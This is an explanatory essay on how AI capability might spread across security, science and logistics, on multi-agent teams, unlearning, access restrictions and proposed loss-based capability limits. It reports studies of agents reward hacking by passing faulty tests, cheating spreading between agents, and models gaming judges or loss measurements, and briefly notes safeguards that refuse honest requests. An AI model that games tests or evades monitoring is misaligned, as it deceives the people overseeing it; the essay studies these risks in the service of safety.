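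Second Thoughts suggested another pattern, in which computers take longest to master complex, open-ended problems and gain the smallest lead over humans on them. Mathematics no longer fits this pattern well. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while it was still running a vending machine much less profitably than a good human strategy probably would. Whether someone can check the answer quickly seems to be a better guide to AI's progress than how complex the problem is.

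A company could try to speed up slow fields by having another model score the work, but researchers might then raise the score without improving the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, most of the judge's approvals were mistakes. If automated researchers trained a model against that judge, the model might learn to produce attractive pictures of bathrooms while the 3D files were useless. Better models should also be better judges, so slow fields may eventually catch up, but a company would still need some real results to check whether its judges had improved.

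### Four paths and their slowest steps

Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains an ability and when that ability affects the physical world. The gap could be days in security but could easily be years in logistics.

Superiority in AI research would spread fastest to hacking. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same practice environments that teach a model to write code and browse the web also make it a good hacker. Anthropic gives a similar account of how its Mythos models became good at hacking. A better coding model could practise on thousands of simulated networks, where software can check whether each break-in worked. To beat real security teams, it would also need to practise staying hidden, which it could do against copies of itself acting as defenders. All of this might fit into one round of training.

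Defence takes longer. Suppose people need 30 days to find and repair a flaw, and a hospital takes another 60 to install the repair. If AI found and repaired the flaw in one day, the total would fall only from 90 days to 61. Installing repairs is therefore the slowest step in security as a whole, and a better model does little to speed it up unless the hospital trusts the model to make changes by itself.

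In mathematics, a better model can start on open problems as soon as its training ends, and a computer can check any proof the model writes in Lean. But a system that surpassed people at all of mathematics would also have to pose good questions and invent useful concepts, and Lean can't check whether a concept is useful. Mathematicians usually find that out over years, as other people build on the concept. AI could shorten the wait by testing whether a new concept simplifies hundreds of known proofs, which needs only computing power. Even so, finding out which concepts are useful is probably the slowest step, unless the aim is human understanding, which is limited by how fast people can read the proofs.

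A better model could propose better biology experiments immediately, but to predict cell behavior better than any expert, it might also need data that doesn't exist yet. If it needed 10,000 results and a robotic laboratory produced 200 a week, collecting them would take 50 weeks. If automated AI research made learning ten times as data-efficient, collecting enough would take five weeks. Further gains in efficiency would hardly help if a single experiment took four weeks, because waiting for experiments would become the slowest step. In medicine, the slowest step is waiting for patients in trials.

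Superiority would take longest to spread to logistics. Software already does most of the calculation well, and a better model could practise management in simulated businesses. It would then need experience in real ones, where it may take months to learn whether a supplier was a good choice. The physical work needs robots, and even if a better model made every existing robot useful overnight, manufacturers would still have to build millions more.

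In *AI 2027*, robots that build more robots start transforming the physical economy in 2028, about a year after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. That seems too fast. If manufacturers started at 10,000 robots a year, they would need about five and a half years to make ten million, even if AI helped them double their output every six months instead of every year. Building and maintaining enough robots is the slowest step, and it accounts for much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee over whether AI will need people for another decade or another fifty years.

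## Can specialist systems be combined into a general one?

A large company can develop a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to ten thousand clinics, which no single person could do. Several AI systems, each better than people in one field, might likewise do together what none of them could do alone. AI could then surpass people in all four fields before any single model did, as soon as somebody connected the right systems.

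### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited job such as translating text or designing a machine part. Some services would coordinate the others. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. A gap between tiles is a task that no existing service can do. One service builds new services, so when someone requests a task in a gap, it can train a system to do that task. The first such request is slow and expensive to meet, but later ones are not. The collection can therefore learn almost anything, even if most of its services are narrow. In the slides for his January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive) does the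 work of the "G" in AGI (general).

His main argument was that specialisation is efficient. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, and merging them would bring little benefit. He also described a 2017 translation model in which one component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks specialised during training without being assigned specialities.

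Part of Drexler's argument is out of date, because ordinary language models can now discuss both organic chemistry and customer relations. He had found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Many of the "specialists" that companies combine today are copies of one general model with different instructions and tools. Separate systems still make sense for work such as steering a robot arm, which needs its own training data and very quick responses.

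The services model also requires AI research, because building new services is AI research. Without the ability to build them, a collection of specialist systems can do only the tasks it already covers.

### DeepMind's patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. They call this a "patchwork AGI", and it could form without anyone planning it. Companies already sell agents with different tools and skills, and shared communication standards let these agents find one another and pass on work. Frontier models are also too expensive for many tasks, which creates a market for cheaper specialists.

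In their example, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. None of the agents could produce the report alone, mostly because each has only some of the tools. One current model with a search engine and a way to run code could probably do it all, so the example illustrates the division of labour better than it shows that the work needs a group.

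If good specialist systems already exist, better software for coordinating them could be the last missing part, and general ability might then appear suddenly. Developers could miss it because they mostly test individual models. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of systems that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many kinds of work.

The group could include people. If the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. By Cotra's removal test, it wouldn't even be adequate at logistics, because goods would stop moving if the people were removed.

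### What happens when a coordinator divides the work?

In most current systems, a coordinating model splits a task into parts and sends each part to another model or a tool. It then checks the results, sends back any that need correcting and combines them. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 sub-agents, while Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation of diminishing returns beyond a handful.

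Dividing work among agents loses some information, because each agent has to summarise what it did for the next one. But a single agent becomes less reliable as the record of its own work grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured both effects in one model that had to reconcile a ledger of transactions. They calculated that a series of fresh agents, each handling five steps, should outperform a single agent after about ten steps. The series did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, though they didn't test the crossover itself.

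The largest controlled comparison is Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and computing budget.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
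| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the stone into place and craft a wall in three steps. A team split these steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages.

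Teams also tended to help less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study used models from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so teams might now add less on these tasks. But most of the teams were copies of one model, so the study is weak evidence about combining systems with different abilities. In a small trial, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

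Newer models show a similar trade-off. In *The More the Better?* (2026), teams reviewing financial documents caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the hidden defects with three of the models. But they raised more false alarms with every model and used more than twice as many tokens.

### Can specialists agree on who is right?

Combining specialists works only if the group follows whichever member knows the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models discuss exam questions and then vote. The teams scored 6.3 to 41.1% below their best member. Telling the teams which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, because the models kept compromising between the expert's answer and the others. Larger teams did worse. But compromising also protected the teams when one member tried to sabotage the work.

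A coordinator that sends chemistry questions to a chemistry system avoids some of this, but it still has to recognise which questions are about chemistry. The relevant facts may also be spread across several specialists. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which each of four agents held facts that the others lacked, and the group could choose correctly only by pooling them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

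Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, but the group used four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

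Agents could search for flaws without relying on one another. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together, the games were bad. Agents running some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by sticking to their own files.

### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a project has ten steps, each dependent on the last, and the AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a hundred steps, the chance falls to 0.6%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the error rate and N is the number of steps.

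If a checker catches a share d of the mistakes, never rejects correct work and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability (1 − ε)(1 + εd). This is because the AI can succeed either on its first try or on the retry after the checker catches a mistake.

| Mistakes the checker catches | One step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
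| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Checking each step works better than checking only the finished project. If the 80% checker looks only at the finished project and orders one complete retry, the success rate is 79% instead of 89%, and the AI has to repeat all ten steps about a third of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of a separate checker. They divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million single moves and asked a model for each move repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. If the right answer competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right and k is the required lead. With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, ten steps in a row would all be right 99.9% of the time.

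A simple program can also solve this puzzle, and few real projects divide into such clear moves. Voting and retrying work only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Suppose half of the 5% error rate comes from steps that the model always gets wrong. Unless someone else does those steps, even a perfect checker with unlimited retries can't raise the success rate for ten steps above 78%.

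Copies of one model often fail in the same way, which is a good reason to use different systems. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. A copy may therefore be a poor checker, while a laboratory test or a person could catch a mistake that every copy makes.

### Does the weakest field set the limit?

An AI system responding to a new disease would have to train a model on the virus's proteins (AI research), design and test a vaccine (science), protect the factory's computers (security) and deliver the doses (logistics). If it succeeded at these jobs 95%, 90%, 95% and 50% of the time, independently of each other, and the project needed all four, the overall success rate would be about 41%.

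Making the first three perfect would raise this only to 50%, while raising logistics from 50% to 75% would bring it to 61%. In a project like this, the weakest field limits the overall result, and improving the others helps little.

But the ceiling isn't fixed. If the system detects a spoiled shipment and can send one more, logistics succeeds 75% of the time without any improvement in skill. The system could also hire an ordinary delivery company. Or the scientific system could design a vaccine that doesn't need a freezer, which would make delivery easier. A strong field can sometimes make up for a weak one, although the vaccine would still have to be delivered.

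Security failures are harder to undo than delivery failures. Resending a shipment replaces the lost doses, but nobody can take back a stolen design, and an attacker who changes the factory's settings can ruin work that had already succeeded. Connecting more systems also gives an attacker more possible ways in.

One field can limit the project's reliability while another limits its speed. Even if delivery were perfect, the project would have to wait for the vaccine trials.

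### Cheating spreads too

The reliability calculation treats agents' mistakes as independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can spread from one agent to another. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, models had to write programs that a faulty test would check. Correct code failed the test, so models could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

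In the basic experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated, perhaps because the rejected code showed them a way to pass.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

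The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The rate fell from 70% to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Handing work to a new agent loses information, which was mostly an advantage here.

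Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The model also mattered a great deal, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that cheating arose in a group of research agents without anyone planting it, and spread through their shared library.

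A group can also fail without any agent breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines teams that behave less safely than the same model alone, because each agent keeps to its own role and no agent looks after the safety of the whole. In the vaccine project, the design agent might leave a test for a toxic impurity to the factory agent, and the factory agent might assume the test has already been done.

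## Can the fields be kept apart on purpose?

A system can design vaccines without being able to break into a network or improve its own training code. AI could therefore surpass people in parts of science or logistics but not in hacking or AI research, and to some extent it already does. Developers can build systems that do only one task, remove particular knowledge from a general model, or restrict who can use some of its abilities.

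### Systems built for one task

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and nobody can do it accurately just by reading the sequence. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold can't write a program or send an email, because it only produces positions for atoms.

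AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from roughly 170,000 examples that laboratories had determined over several decades. Few tasks come with that much data and such a clear question. Route planning also suits a narrow system, but deciding which disease to study doesn't, and neither does dealing with a supplier who has stopped answering emails. A society that relied on narrow systems would have superhuman scientific instruments, but people would still have to do most of a scientist's job.

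Narrow systems can also be dangerous in their own field. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design model to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents, though the researchers didn't make any of them.

Governments could pay for more AI systems built for narrow purposes. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, computing power and advance promises to buy a product as ways to steer AI towards uses such as treating neglected diseases. But companies have good reason to prefer general models, because they can sell the same model to a hospital, a bank and a shipping firm.

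### Can a developer remove dangerous knowledge?

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues tested unlearning, which changes a finished model to remove particular knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of text. The training pushed the model's internal activity in a random direction on text about dangerous subjects, so that later parts of the network couldn't use it. It kept the activity on ordinary text as it was. The table shows the model's scores on multiple-choice tests where guessing gives 25%.

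| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for biological attacks | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Knowledge useful for hacking | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The model lost more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing on both dangerous subjects, while losing very little general knowledge on average. It still did well in college biology and computer science, but it lost much of its knowledge of the related subjects of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network administrators need.

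The knowledge wasn't gone, either. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it by training such a model on just ten unrelated examples.

Filtering removes the dangerous texts from the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025 with models of 6.9 billion parameters and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. However, they could use dangerous information given in the prompt.

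Filters also miss some material. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, filtering lowered a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing only a third of its advantage over random guessing.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security. Organisations that work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement avoids the main drawback of unlearning, because a virologist can still get a model with knowledge of virology.

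OpenAI similarly limits who can use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work, and it gives accounts that look risky a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

These safeguards also stop legitimate work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 5,000 honest ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt work that had no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent had been running for a long time.

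Restricting access keeps users away from an ability without removing it. Someone who steals the model can run it without the monitors and train it to stop refusing. Filtering would hold up better after a theft, which makes it more suitable for models that anyone can download.

### Why is AI research hard to remove?

Most people don't need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, so a model without that knowledge is still useful to nearly everyone. AI research depends much more on ordinary technical skills. Suppose a delivery company's forecasts have become less accurate. An engineer reads the code, checks whether the data has changed, reruns the program with one setting altered and decides whether the difference is just noise. A researcher whose language model has got worse does much the same, so a model that couldn't help the researcher wouldn't be much use to the delivery company.

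A developer could filter out papers about language models and leave everything else. But an AI company could then give the model those papers to read, and O'Brien's results suggest that the model could use them. Removing mathematics or coding would be more effective, but it would make the model useless for most of science.

AI research also overlaps with security. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts security engineering as part of an AI company's software research, alongside running experiments and building infrastructure. A company that removed its model's knowledge of security flaws would also make the model worse at protecting the company's own systems.

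Restricting access to a model does little to limit its use for AI research, because the people most able to use it that way work at the company that made it. Fable's special safeguards cover biology and security, not AI research.

If the skill can't be removed, governments or companies could still limit the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting how much computing power AI companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition of this work that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't avoid by relabelling their projects. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions, but it would discourage safety research and serving customers. So they allow exceptions, but when in doubt they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

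In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the simpler limit of waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The company could presumably use the model for other work during the wait. This seems a more practical way to separate AI research from other fields than trying to make a model forget how to do it, although someone would have to check that the company was keeping to the limit.

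### What do separate thresholds miss?

AI companies' safety policies already treat the fields separately. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release if a model is rated High in any field, and also during development if it is rated Critical. Google DeepMind has separate levels for similar fields. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research, but for hacking it only committed the company to keep assessing the risk.

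Separate thresholds are useful because they show which safeguards are needed. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs to refuse certain questions, while one that does most of a company's research needs close monitoring inside the company.

Separate thresholds for each field work less well when one ability can replace another. A model might test below the biology threshold but be good enough at AI research to train a specialist biology model that exceeds it. A model skilled at hacking could steal such a specialist model instead. Testing each model alone also misses what a group of agents with different skills could do together.

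Suppose a model could cause the same disaster in three independent ways, each with a 40% chance of success, and the threshold for each is 50%. The model would pass all three tests, but its chance of succeeding in at least one way would be 78%. If the disaster instead required success in all three, the chance would be only 6%. So how much risk the separate tests miss depends on whether the abilities are alternatives or steps in one plan.

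Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold that takes some of this into account. A model would reach it if it could improve itself or other systems enough to cause a catastrophe, such as tens of millions of deaths, within about a year. It would have to do this with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The threshold covers what a model could lead to as well as what it can do now, but testing for it safely would be very difficult.

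Their other threshold is easier to estimate. A company reaches it when giving up AI would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If Cotra is right that AI has made Anthropic's software progress two to three times as fast, giving up AI would slow that progress by half to two-thirds. Laying off half the staff should slow it by no more than about half, so Anthropic has probably reached this threshold or come close to it.

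### OpenAI's proposal to limit general ability

If abilities are hard to separate, companies could limit all of them at once. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers wouldn't cross a limit until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. That is a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so predicting each token was on average as hard as picking from 2.7 equally likely tokens.

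Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human ability, and to relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

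One advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to guess which ability will become dangerous first. The general factor in test scores also suggests that one number can capture much of a model's ability. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, so a limit could stop a training run before a dangerous model exists. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

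### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit.

The first problem is that a limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

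Those are large differences. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's loss was also roughly the same as o3's, although their scores were 22 points apart. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, on which the best score rises by about 14 points a year, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so assigns almost no probability to tokens containing it. Suppose the model's loss would normally be 0.5. If those tokens make up 1% of the test and each adds a loss of 20, the average rises to about 0.7. An auditor would notice a trick this crude, but a small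 change to the training data might be much harder to detect.

Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, then make a large jump in capability when it rose.

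Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the difficulties. Larsen and colleagues list four from his post, including that progress also happens outside pretraining and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Another is comparing loss between companies. If the total loss on a file is 200, a model that splits the file into 400 tokens has a loss of 0.5 per token, while one that splits it into 250 has a loss of 0.8. Companies could fix that by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would still need text that none of them had trained on.

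The two sides are closer than they seem. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan wants to keep loss but add three more measures: general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan makes a convincing case against a limit based on loss alone, but his additional measures mostly require a finished model, so loss would still be useful as an early warning. Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow AI development.

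A limit on language models' loss wouldn't apply to AlphaFold or a route planner, so narrow systems could keep improving while general models stayed at the limit. The limit also wouldn't remove abilities that general models already have. OpenAI would still need to control who can use Astra for hacking, even if nobody trained a better model.
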